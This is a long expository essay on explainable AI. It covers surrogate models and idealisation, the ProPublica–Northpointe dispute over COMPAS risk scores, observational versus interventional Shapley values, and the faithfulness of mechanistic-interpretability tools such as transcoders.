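Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the rationalisation objection three premises: an explanation method computes a different function from the black box, it sometimes makes a different prediction, and an explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises and Rudin's claim that a perfect surrogate would remove the need for the black box, but rejects the third premise.

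Science gives grounds for rejecting it, because scientific models with both faults often provide understanding. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. The theory behind it treats molecules as if they didn't interact, which is false. The van der Waals equation corrects for their interactions and is more accurate but harder to use. Students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases.

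A more extreme example concerns vampire bats, which share regurgitated blood with bats that failed to feed. Biologists explain this habit with a model that relies on deliberately false assumptions, called idealisations. It assumes that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. The model still shows how helping others can benefit the helper in the long run if they return the favour.

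Fleisher lists three benefits of idealisation that also serve as signs of it, and finds all three in LIME:

- Simplification. A person could calculate LIME's linear model by hand, given time, but not the neural network it describes.
- Flagging. The gas law sets molecular interactions to zero, which tells a competent user that they hardly matter. LIME likewise gives unimportant features a weight of zero, or greys out the unimportant parts of a picture.
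- Focus. The bat model leaves out things that do matter, such as sexual reproduction, so that one causal pattern stands out. LIME ignores the effects of large changes to an input, because a loan applicant is usually more interested in small ones.

Simplification is weak evidence by itself, as Fleisher acknowledges, because it is easy to invent a simple model that is false and useless. Flagging is more doubtful. Physicists can add molecular interactions back into the equation and calculate how little they matter at low pressure, but no similar calculation supports LIME's zeros. LIME shows at most $K$ words, so if a prediction depends equally on 12 words and $K$ is 6, it gives zero weight to six words that matter as much as the six it lists. A reader therefore can't tell whether a word got a zero because it was irrelevant or because the list was full.

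Fleisher considers a more general version of this worry, that if nobody understands the black box, nobody can know whether LIME's account of it is a just-so story. Fleisher replies that scientists are in the same position with the climate or subatomic particles, and that we should judge surrogates as scientists judge their models, by how well they fit the evidence and predict new observations. Fleisher concedes that many current uses of surrogates may not meet this standard, since different methods often disagree about which features matter most and some are easy to manipulate. Fleisher concludes only that there is no objection in principle to explaining a black box with a model that works differently.

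That conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't cover every use. A bank that refuses someone a loan owes them a justification, and Fleisher says that a justification has to be true. If the bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, that has to be the real reason for the refusal. A false explanation might still help the bank's engineers, but it wouldn't justify the decision to the applicant.

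### A toy model of another model

Fleisher's main example is a local method. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, discusses global surrogates simple enough for non-experts, such as rule lists and small decision trees, and compares them to the toy models of science. He finds an important difference in what they represent. A toy model in science usually represents something in the world, as does the full-scale model it simplifies, while a toy surrogate represents another model. It describes that model only at the level of inputs and outputs, with no information about the algorithm that connects them.

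Páez doubts that toy surrogates fit either of the usual kinds of idealisation. A Galilean idealisation is a temporary simplification that scientists hope to remove as their methods improve, but removing the simplifications from a surrogate would only turn it back into the black box. An Aristotelian idealisation strips a phenomenon down to the true causes that make a difference. Several surrogates with different features and weights can fit a black box equally well, so they can't all have isolated its true causes.

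Páez attributes this variety to the lack of a "ground truth to which they must respond". That goes too far, because a black box has definite weights and performs definite calculations, even if the fitting algorithm never sees them. An engineer with access could find out which of two equally good surrogates describes them better. Also, only one of his three main examples, a decision tree for diabetes risk, is a surrogate for a black box. The other two, a stroke-risk rule list and a checklist for pretrial release, are direct models.

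Páez's positive account is more useful. He holds that a person understands a black box if she can use it successfully and reason correctly about what it would do in other circumstances. To be a tool for acquiring that ability, a surrogate has to approximate the black box reasonably well, and user studies have to show that people understand the surrogate. In a study of the diabetes tree, participants correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups with the tree than with a rule list extracted by another method.

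This makes understanding something that researchers can measure, and the results so far are mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped users predict how changes in the input would affect a model's output. They also cite a study in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with highlighted X-rays, though highlighting is not a surrogate. Other studies they cite found that explanations increased overreliance on the system or made joint decisions worse, and one found that explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones. Researchers also often don't measure understanding at all. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included user studies.

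### Telling idealisation from deception

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone isn't the problem, but thinks that comparing a method with the gas law needs its own justification for each method. Some scientific simplifications fail. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that emissions from roads spread only five kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. The assumption saved computing time, but it led the model to attribute too much of the pollution to farms and too little to roads, and the modellers later removed it.

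Sullivan's test has four stages:

1. Purpose. Decide what the explanation is for in this setting. A developer looking for bugs and a patient deciding whether to trust a diagnosis need different things.
2. Practice. Name the type of idealisation and justify it for that purpose.
3. Ideals and rules. Say what standards this type of idealisation has to meet, turn them into a measurable rule, and check whether the method passes.
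4. Presentation. Make sure that the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits.

An idealisation succeeds if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together. As a working hypothesis, Sullivan assumes that explanation methods aim at minimalist idealisation, which may distort only the things that make no difference to the outcome. This is close to what Páez calls Aristotelian idealisation. With $f$ for the black box and $g$ for the explanation model, Sullivan considers three possible rules:

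| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Map | $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ |
| Elimination | $f$ gives the same prediction after someone removes any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant |
| Probability | One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold $t$ |

Feature-importance methods such as LIME fail the map rule. Sullivan cites tests in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the black box, with LIME often lower. That might satisfy the probability rule if the threshold is low enough, and might be adequate for debugging. It probably wouldn't satisfy a user who wants the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule directly, but other researchers had built classifiers that hid their most important feature from both LIME and its rival SHAP.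 This suggests that the methods don't reliably satisfy the elimination rule.

Counterfactual methods fail for a different reason. They look for a small change to the input that would reverse the prediction, such as a higher income or less debt. Sullivan points out that such a change can be used to explain the decision or to tell people what they can do about it. If an applicant's gender made the biggest difference, a list of practical steps will leave out the main cause. Good advice also depends on how features affect one another in the real world, which most of these methods don't model. The advice is nevertheless often presented as an explanation of the model.

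These findings are less decisive than they sound, because they come from a qualitative analysis of earlier experiments and depend on the assumption that the methods aim at minimalist idealisation. The map rule is also too strict. It repeats Rudin's demand for perfect fidelity, and the gas law itself would fail it, since it predicts poorly at high pressure. A fairer rule would require agreement only within a stated range of inputs.

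The elimination rule is more promising because it tests what an explanation leaves out. Suppose the black box in the loan example relies on the ratio of debt to income. If the bank changes applicant 8's ratio and keeps her late payments the same, the prediction may change, which would show that the tree ignores something that matters. But a bank can't delete a debt ratio from an application the way LIME can delete a word from a document. It has to substitute another value, and the result may depend on which one it picks.

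Sullivan also suggests using several idealised models instead of one. Chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds because each captures something the other misses, and engineers could combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals in the same way. They would need a rule for resolving conflicts between the methods, and ordinary users might find several explanations more confusing than one. The approach seems better suited to auditing a model than to explaining a decision to the person it affects.

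### What is left of the argument

Rudin is right that if no readable model matches a black box on every input, any readable surrogate that claims to cover every input is wrong about some of them. If a readable model does match it, an organisation that is free to choose should use the readable one. But partial explanations can be entirely correct, and users can often detect a surrogate's wrong prediction by querying the black box. The 90% argument holds mainly where users can't detect errors this way, or where they act on what the surrogate implies about inputs nobody has checked.

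Rudin also points out a practical problem that none of the replies solves. A team that adds a surrogate to a faulty black box has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. When the surrogate shows something odd, the team has to find out which model is responsible.

Rudin considers it a more important problem than imperfect agreement that a surrogate can predict almost exactly what the black box predicts while using completely different features. For example, it might use race where the black box uses age and criminal history. Higher fidelity doesn't solve this problem. Calling the surrogate an idealisation doesn't either, because a minimalist idealisation may be wrong about many things but has to be right about which features make a difference.

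## When a surrogate gives the same predictions for different reasons

A surrogate that uses different features can match a black box's predictions because features in real data tend to be correlated. If one feature predicts another well, a model that uses the first can imitate a model that uses the second.

### Two rules that agree about 900 people

Imagine records on 1,000 people in two groups of 500. In the first group, 450 people have many prior offences, and in the second only 50 do. The black box uses only prior offences, predicting arrest for anyone with many and no arrest for anyone else. An analyst whose data include the group but not the offences fits a surrogate with a single rule, "predict arrest for the first group".

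| | Many offences | Few offences |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 450 people: both predict arrest | 50 people: only the surrogate predicts arrest |
| Second group | 50 people: only the black box predicts arrest | 450 people: neither predicts arrest |

The two models agree about 900 of the 1,000 people, so fidelity is 90%. If we switch everyone's group and leave the offences alone, the black box's predictions stay the same, because group isn't one of its inputs. The surrogate's predictions all change, and its fidelity drops to 10%. The surrogate implies that anyone in the first group would have got a better prediction in the second, which is false for all of them.

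Higher fidelity wouldn't rule this out. If the numbers with many offences were 495 and 5, the same surrogate would agree with the black box 99% of the time. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) gives an extreme example with two features that always have the same value. The black box tests whether one feature is at least zero, and the surrogate tests whether the other is. The two models agree on every case that occurs, even though they share no features.

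In the example, all the evidence against the surrogate comes from the 100 people on whom the models disagree. The black box follows offences in each of those cases. An analyst who had the offence records would soon notice this, and an ordinary tree-growing algorithm given both columns would split on offences and match the black box perfectly. So the mistake usually happens only when the feature that the black box uses is missing from the analyst's data, badly recorded, or entered too crudely to show its effect. All of these problems came up in the dispute over COMPAS.

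### A regression on COMPAS scores

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the COMPAS score was biased against black defendants. The questionnaire behind the score has 137 questions, none of them about race. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, kept the calculations secret, so neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing a racial disparity.

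The reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes what they did next. For 6,172 defendants, they fitted a logistic regression to the probability $p$ that COMPAS rated a person medium or high risk instead of low:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1.526 + 0.477\,(\text{black}) + 1.308\,(\text{under 25}) - 1.356\,(\text{over 45}) + 0.269\,(\text{priors}) + \cdots$$

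"Priors" is a count of earlier offences, and the other terms shown are 1 if they apply and 0 if they don't. The terms left out cover sex, other races, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

In this formula, being black raises the log odds of a higher score about as much as 1.8 extra prior offences. For a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend, the formula gives an 18% chance of a medium or high rating if he is white and 26% if he is black. The ratio of the two is ProPublica's best-known result, that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. For the separate score that predicts violent crime, the figure was 77%.

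Rudin objects that the regression is a surrogate that happens to include race, and that it was wrong to infer from it that COMPAS uses the same important features. If COMPAS scores depend on age in a way the regression can't represent, and race is correlated with age, then the regression's coefficient for race will include some of the effect of age.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* describes the regression more modestly, as a search for a possible relationship between race and high scores among otherwise similar people. That description is fair. One of the variables is whether each person later reoffended, which had not yet happened when COMPAS produced the score, so the regression can't have been an attempt to reconstruct the calculation. But *Machine Bias* said the test had "isolated the effect of race", and most people would take that to mean that race affects the score.

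### Subtracting age from the score

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover part of COMPAS's real calculation. According to the company's guide, COMPAS multiplies age, age at first arrest and several subscales by fixed weights and adds up the results. The subscales include criminal history, substance abuse, and work and education.

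Everything in that sum except the two age terms can only raise the score. Among people of a given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone with a clean record whose first arrest is the current one. In a plot of every score against age, the bottom edge of the points should then show what age alone contributes. This works even though many of the other inputs are missing, as long as the data include at least one such person at most ages.

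Rudin and colleagues found that the edge is a curve, not the straight line the guide implies. Each extra year of age lowers the general score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.033 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violent score falls much more steeply among the young, by 0.205 points a year up to about 22.

ProPublica's regression sorted ages into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. The median black defendant was 27 and the median white defendant was 33. The regression treats those two ages as identical, while the curve for the general score puts the 27-year-old about 0.34 points higher. Some of that difference would show up in the regression as an effect of race.

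Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and tried to predict the remainder using criminal history, with and without race. They expected race to improve the predictions if the missing subscales mattered a lot, because they thought answers about work and drugs would be strongly correlated with race. The table gives the typical error of each prediction in raw score points.

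| Method | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violent score, without race | Violent score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Adding race reduced the error by only 2% or 3%. For every model that used race, another did nearly as well without it. Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account.

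The phrase "at most weakly" fits the evidence. Including race reduced the error a little in all eight comparisons, and a 2% or 3% reduction means that race accounts for roughly 3% to 6% of the variation that the other features left unexplained. Most of that variation is still unexplained because the researchers lacked all 12 work and education items and all 10 substance abuse items. Their reconstruction is also a surrogate, as they more or less acknowledge. It assumes that COMPAS adds its terms together, and only the company can check that.

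Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) report in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that Northpointe, in its reply, called the formula in its guide informal and said that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. They reasonably take this as a hint that COMPAS does transform age.

The same reply exposed a weakness in another of their findings. They had concluded that COMPAS depended surprisingly little on criminal history, but they had counted charges. Northpointe said that COMPAS counts arrests. When they counted arrests instead, the relationship was somewhat clearer. Criminal history had looked unimportant at least partly because they had measured the wrong thing, which is much the same problem they had found in the race regression. They also credit ProPublica's reporters for publishing their data and code, without which the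 flaws could not have been found.

### Unequal error rates

ProPublica's second claim doesn't depend on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants. These figures come from counting scores and outcomes, so they would be the same however COMPAS produced the scores, and discoveries about the age curve can't refute them.

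In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp disputed what the figures mean. They argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that a difference in average scores between races doesn't make a test biased. The usual standard in testing is whether a given score predicts the same thing for everyone, and they found that it nearly did. Among people with low scores, police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of black defendants. For medium scores the figures were 53% and 56%, and for high scores 73% and 75%. Northpointe, also known as Equivant, makes the same defence in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the scores are equally accurate for both groups.

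Both sides can be right about the numbers. In the data that Flores and colleagues used, police rearrested 52% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants within two years. If a score means about the same thing in both groups, a larger share of the group with the higher rearrest rate will get high scores, and so will a larger share of its members who will never be rearrested.

The critics also objected to counting medium scores as high. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, the ratio got worse: 16% of black defendants who didn't reoffend had one, compared with 5% of white defendants. Broward County was using the scales on people awaiting trial, so it was reasonable to test them on that group, even though, as the critics pointed out, Northpointe had developed them for people on probation or parole.

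Rudin and colleagues show that a model can easily have unequal error rates across racial groups without using race. They tested a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and no one else. Its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, because they tended to be younger. The gap for COMPAS was about twice as large, but a very simple model that uses age and prior offences produces a gap similar to that of COMPAS.

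They then argue that the error-rate comparison is invalid because it doesn't control for age and criminal history. That is a good objection to treating the gap as evidence that COMPAS uses race, but a poor reason to dismiss the gap itself. A person who stays in jail because of a mistaken high-risk score is harmed just as much whether the score relied on race or age, and a county may want to know which of its residents are harmed this way most often.

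### Queries that separate the features

An analyst who can query a black box can create cases in which correlated features differ. In the example of the two groups, the analyst could invent 1,000 people, choose each person's group and offence record by separate coin flips, and get the black box's prediction for each. The surrogate that relies on group would agree with the black box only about half the time, and a new tree fitted to these predictions would use offences. LIME's random deletion of words also varies features independently, and the cases that TREPAN generates come close to doing so. Correlated features therefore cause the most trouble for surrogates fitted to existing records.

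ProPublica had only existing records, so it could not resubmit a defendant's questionnaire with one answer changed to see whether the score changed. It didn't have most of the answers anyway.

Even with unlimited queries, varying features independently creates people who can't exist, such as a 19-year-old whose first arrest was at 30. A black box trained on real cases had no examples of such people, so its predictions for them may be erratic, and a feature that matters only for them may look important. The analyst can make the queries more realistic by changing features together, as they change in life, but this makes it harder to separate one feature's effect from another's.

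The analyst also has to know what the inputs are. If a black box receives an answer about employment that the analyst never sees, queries show only how it behaves with that answer fixed at some default. The problem is worse with existing records, because a surrogate fitted to them attributes a hidden input's influence to whatever is correlated with it. Rudin and colleagues criticize two other attempts to explain COMPAS for this. They think one used the right kind of model, but if age is correlated with the missing survey answers, the fitted age effect will include some of those answers' influence.

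A proxy, a feature that carries much the same information as another, is harder still. Suppose the black box receives people's postcodes but not their group labels, and everyone in the first group lives in one postcode and everyone in the second lives in another. Switching the group labels would change nothing, but the black box's predictions could still differ between the groups as much as if it used the labels.

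COMPAS has no question about race, so a test that switched a defendant's race and kept the answers the same would find no effect by construction. Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, told ProPublica that it is difficult to build a risk score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that accuracy goes down without them. Queries could show how much COMPAS relies on a question about work, but not whether a court should accept that reliance.

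### Using a feature and being associated with it

The statement "COMPAS depends on race" can mean that COMPAS uses race to calculate its score, or that knowing a defendant's race helps someone guess the score. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* examines this ambiguity in Shapley values, a popular way of dividing the credit for one prediction among the features.

The method starts from the average prediction and reveals a person's features one at a time. It records how far the expected prediction moves at each step, then averages each feature's contribution over every possible order. The result depends on how the method fills in the features that it hasn't revealed yet. If $S$ is the set of revealed features and $x_S$ their values, the two main options are

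$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

The observational version fills in the unrevealed features with values from people who match on the revealed ones. The interventional version fixes the revealed features and fills in the others with values from everybody, which breaks any correlation between the two sets of features.

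For someone in the first group with many offences, the black box predicts 1, meaning arrest. The average prediction is 0.5, so the features share 0.5 of credit. In the interventional version, offences get all of it, because revealing the group never changes the prediction.

In the observational version, revealing the group first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, because 90% of that group have many offences. Revealing the offences then adds the last 0.1. In the other order, offences add 0.5 and group adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, group gets 0.2 and offences get 0.3, so two-fifths of the credit goes to a feature that the black box never receives.

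The same thing happens with real data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* describes a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional Shapley value was zero. Its observational Shapley value was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with features the model used.

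Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, consider such attributions counterintuitive and propose an axiom: a feature that never changes the output should get zero attribution. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* replies that the right attribution depends on the question being asked, and tests this in two settings.

The first was a model of loan defaults. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. The observational ranking had given credit to features that were only correlated with those in the model, and changing them had little effect on the prediction. An applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision needs the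 interventional version.

In the second, the researchers took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated cluster and drop the others. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it gave some credit to genes that the lasso had left out. But the researchers got similar results from the interventional version by fitting a different linear model, which shares weight among correlated genes. That took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours. If the aim is to learn about the genes, it seems better to change the model than to give credit to features that the old one doesn't use.

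*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a continuing debate about when to use each version. It also notes that the observational version has a practical disadvantage because it requires estimating how the features depend on one another, which is difficult.

The race coefficient in ProPublica's regression is closer to the observational kind. It is evidence that race was associated with the score, given the other variables as the reporters coded them. Such evidence can be useful in an audit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* suggests that observational values can help detect a model that implicitly depends on a sensitive feature its builders left out. But these values don't show why the builders chose their inputs. In the two-group example, group gets 0.2 whether the builders chose offences because offences predict arrest or because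 they wanted a substitute for group.

### What people infer from the features they see

People who read a surrogate may confuse these meanings. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with how judges decide on bail. They first asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

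The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They fitted three surrogates to it, each with a fidelity above 97%. They showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of the surrogates, and asked whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender appear | Jail and court record appear | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
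|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All four groups of students judged the same model, but trust ranged from 9.1% to 88% depending on which features they saw, even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. The students' written reasons mostly concerned race and gender. Fidelity had no visible effect, and the surrogate with the highest fidelity produced nearly the lowest trust. An owner with something to hide could exploit this by choosing which features the surrogate shows.

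Each group had only about ten people, and a law student answering an online question risks nothing by saying yes. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who saw the first surrogate were right to distrust the model, even though that surrogate listed two features the model didn't use.

Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students an interactive tool instead of a single surrogate. The students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it made predictions for defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six said they would trust the model.

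## Approximations built from a network's internal workings

A surrogate can match a black box's predictions while relying on the wrong features, partly because it is fitted only to those predictions. Engineers with full access to a neural network can also record what every part of it computes and build a simpler version from those recordings.

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that builds approximations from a network's internal workings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output), layer by layer, on a stated distribution of inputs. This standard is much stricter than requiring the same outputs.

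Researchers have three main ways to simplify a network from within:

- Projection or clustering. They keep the network but make its activations coarser, either by dropping most of their dimensions or by replacing similar activations with a single average.
- Subcircuits. They keep some of the network's neurons and connections and remove the rest.
- Transcoders. They replace a layer with a more readable substitute, trained to give the same output as the layer when it receives the same input.

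### Bracket matching in fewer dimensions

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about the first approach in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that fits is ")", because the round bracket is still open. The strings used 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep, and the test was to predict closing brackets at least ten positions after the brackets they closed.

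The networks solved this with attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head computes a list of numbers called a query. It also computes a list called a key for every position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that key's position. In these networks, the second-layer head copied mostly from the most recent unclosed bracket.

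Friedman and colleagues made three simplified versions of that head. In the first, they projected the keys and queries onto the few directions in which they varied most. In the second, they sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. In the third, they made the head copy only from the best-matching position instead of from a weighted mixture of positions.

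On strings whose structure had appeared in training, the network simplified to just four dimensions made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the projected and clustered versions disagreed with it considerably more often. An eight-dimensional version also did badly on some strings nested 11 or 12 levels deep that the original handled correctly.

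This is probably because the main directions capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. Those facts may be enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones require finer distinctions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of strings could help. That wouldn't always work, because a projection keeps whatever varies most, and a network can depend on something that varies very little to handle a new situation.

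The third simplification erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on new structures but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time. Someone who had studied only the simplified network would have overestimated how well the original handled deeper nesting.

The same problem appeared in somewhat larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified and original networks agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although more deeply nested Java made no clear difference. The gap was widest for words that had occurred earlier in the same function. Simplifying one head, which seemed to copy such words, cut agreement on them to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages.

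These networks were small, and a real interpretation often simplifies many components at once, which could make the gaps larger. The results also depend on the evaluation distribution, as they do for surrogates fitted from outside. Access to the internals doesn't remove this dependence, because the engineers still have to choose which inputs to record.

### Replacing layers with transcoders

Most of the neurons in a transformer are in its MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron), which process each position separately. A single neuron there often responds to many unrelated things, so reading the neurons one by one can be hopeless. A transcoder is supposed to give the reader better units. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines it, a transcoder takes the layer's input $h$ and computes a long list of features $z$, from which it predicts the layer's output $\hat{y}$:

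$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ sets most features to zero, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$. The transcoders in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) have 163,840 features per layer, but only a small fraction are active at any moment. Researchers hope each feature represents one recognisable concept, and they try to identify that concept from the text that activates the feature.

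Researchers can build a replacement model by replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder. In one version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. To study a single prompt, researchers usually copy the attention patterns from the original model and add an error term at each layer equal to the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's. The replacement model then reproduces the original's activations exactly on that prompt.

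That exact match is not evidence that the transcoders are right. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss, so the match would be exact however bad the transcoders were. Similarly, the one-test tree for the ten loan applicants would have perfect fidelity if someone attached a note correcting it for applicant 6. A more informative test removes the error terms. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model that ran entirely on cross-layer transcoders had the same most likely next word as the original on only about 50% of prompts from a large collection of text.

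### The same outputs by a different mechanism

A transcoder that made no errors at all on its training data could still work differently from the layer it replaces. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example in an informal note that he asks readers to treat as preliminary. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative values:

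$$y_i = \max(0, x_i) + \max(0, -x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on inputs that each consist mostly of zeros rediscovers almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this one input and produced the whole output for it. The original layer has no such feature and processes the repeated input like any other.

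A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that no input is negative, so the original layer just copies each number with one neuron apiece. In training, at most one of the first three numbers is above zero, except in the repeated input, where all three are 1. Consider a transcoder with these four features:

$$a_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 - x_2 - x_3), \quad a_2 = \max(0,\,x_2 - x_1 - x_3), \quad a_3 = \max(0,\,x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$$

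$$m = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

Its three outputs are $a_1 + m$, $a_2 + m$ and $a_3 + m$.

| Input | In training? | Original's output | Transcoder's output | Active neurons in original | Active features in transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | Yes | (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Yes, often | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | No | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 3 | 1 |
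| (1, 1, 0) | No | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The transcoder reproduces the original's output exactly on every training input. Training also penalises active features, because a reader can follow a small number more easily. On the repeated input, the transcoder uses one active feature where the original uses three neurons, so the penalty favours memorising that input, which is the wrong mechanism. Memorising it would bring too little benefit to be worthwhile if the input were rare, and none without the penalty.

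Olah argues that matching a network layer by layer limits how far the approximation's mechanism can diverge from the network's. He compares this to sorting. Many algorithms can put a list in order, but two that must have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. Similarly, a transcoder has to reproduce the network's activations after each layer using a single step of its own, whereas a surrogate fitted only to the network's final predictions can compute them in any way.

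The network could still use a different mechanism from the transcoder's inside that step. A transcoder is a surrogate for one layer, and like any surrogate, it has to match the original only on the inputs used to fit it. The transcoder in the table would meet even Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard on its training data, unless the comparison also covered the neurons inside the layer.

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the outputs respond to small changes in the input. The table of these responses is called the Jacobian. In the simplified example, lowering the first number from 1 to 0.9 changes only the first output of the original layer, but it changes all three outputs of the transcoder. Training can penalise the difference:

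$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Calculating this in full would take a great deal of computation, but random directions give an estimate with much less. The penalty removed the memorised feature in Olah's toy model, although some other features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder could still reduce the penalty by using barely active features with large weights, and Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable. Real networks seem to pack several concepts into the same neurons, which adds small responses to the Jacobian that a clean explanation should leave out.

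### Transcoders in trained language models

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for the same problem in real models, using 13 publicly available transcoders for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Many features were near-copies of single neurons in the original layer, and in late layers these made up roughly half or more of all feature activity. The near-copies responded to small changes much as the original layer did, but the other features mostly did not, and their weights had stayed closer to their random initial values.

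Retraining gave a similar but less clear result. In a transcoder with about a million features, only some 22,000 had a close match after retraining from a different random start. About 10,500 of those were near-copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only these near-copies correspond stably to something in the layer. That seems too strong, because more than half of the recurring features were of other kinds. But the great majority of features had no close match, and it is hard to see how they could all be parts of the original mechanism.

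They also built a replacement model directly from the most active neurons, with a small trained correction. It reproduced each layer's output less accurately than the transcoders did, yet its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder learns in order to match a layer's output therefore seems not to affect the model's predictions. Transcoders were clearly better at detecting particular pairs of adjacent words. The best transcoder feature for a pair was most active on that pair 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. But a feature can be good at detecting something in the text without being a step in the layer's calculation.

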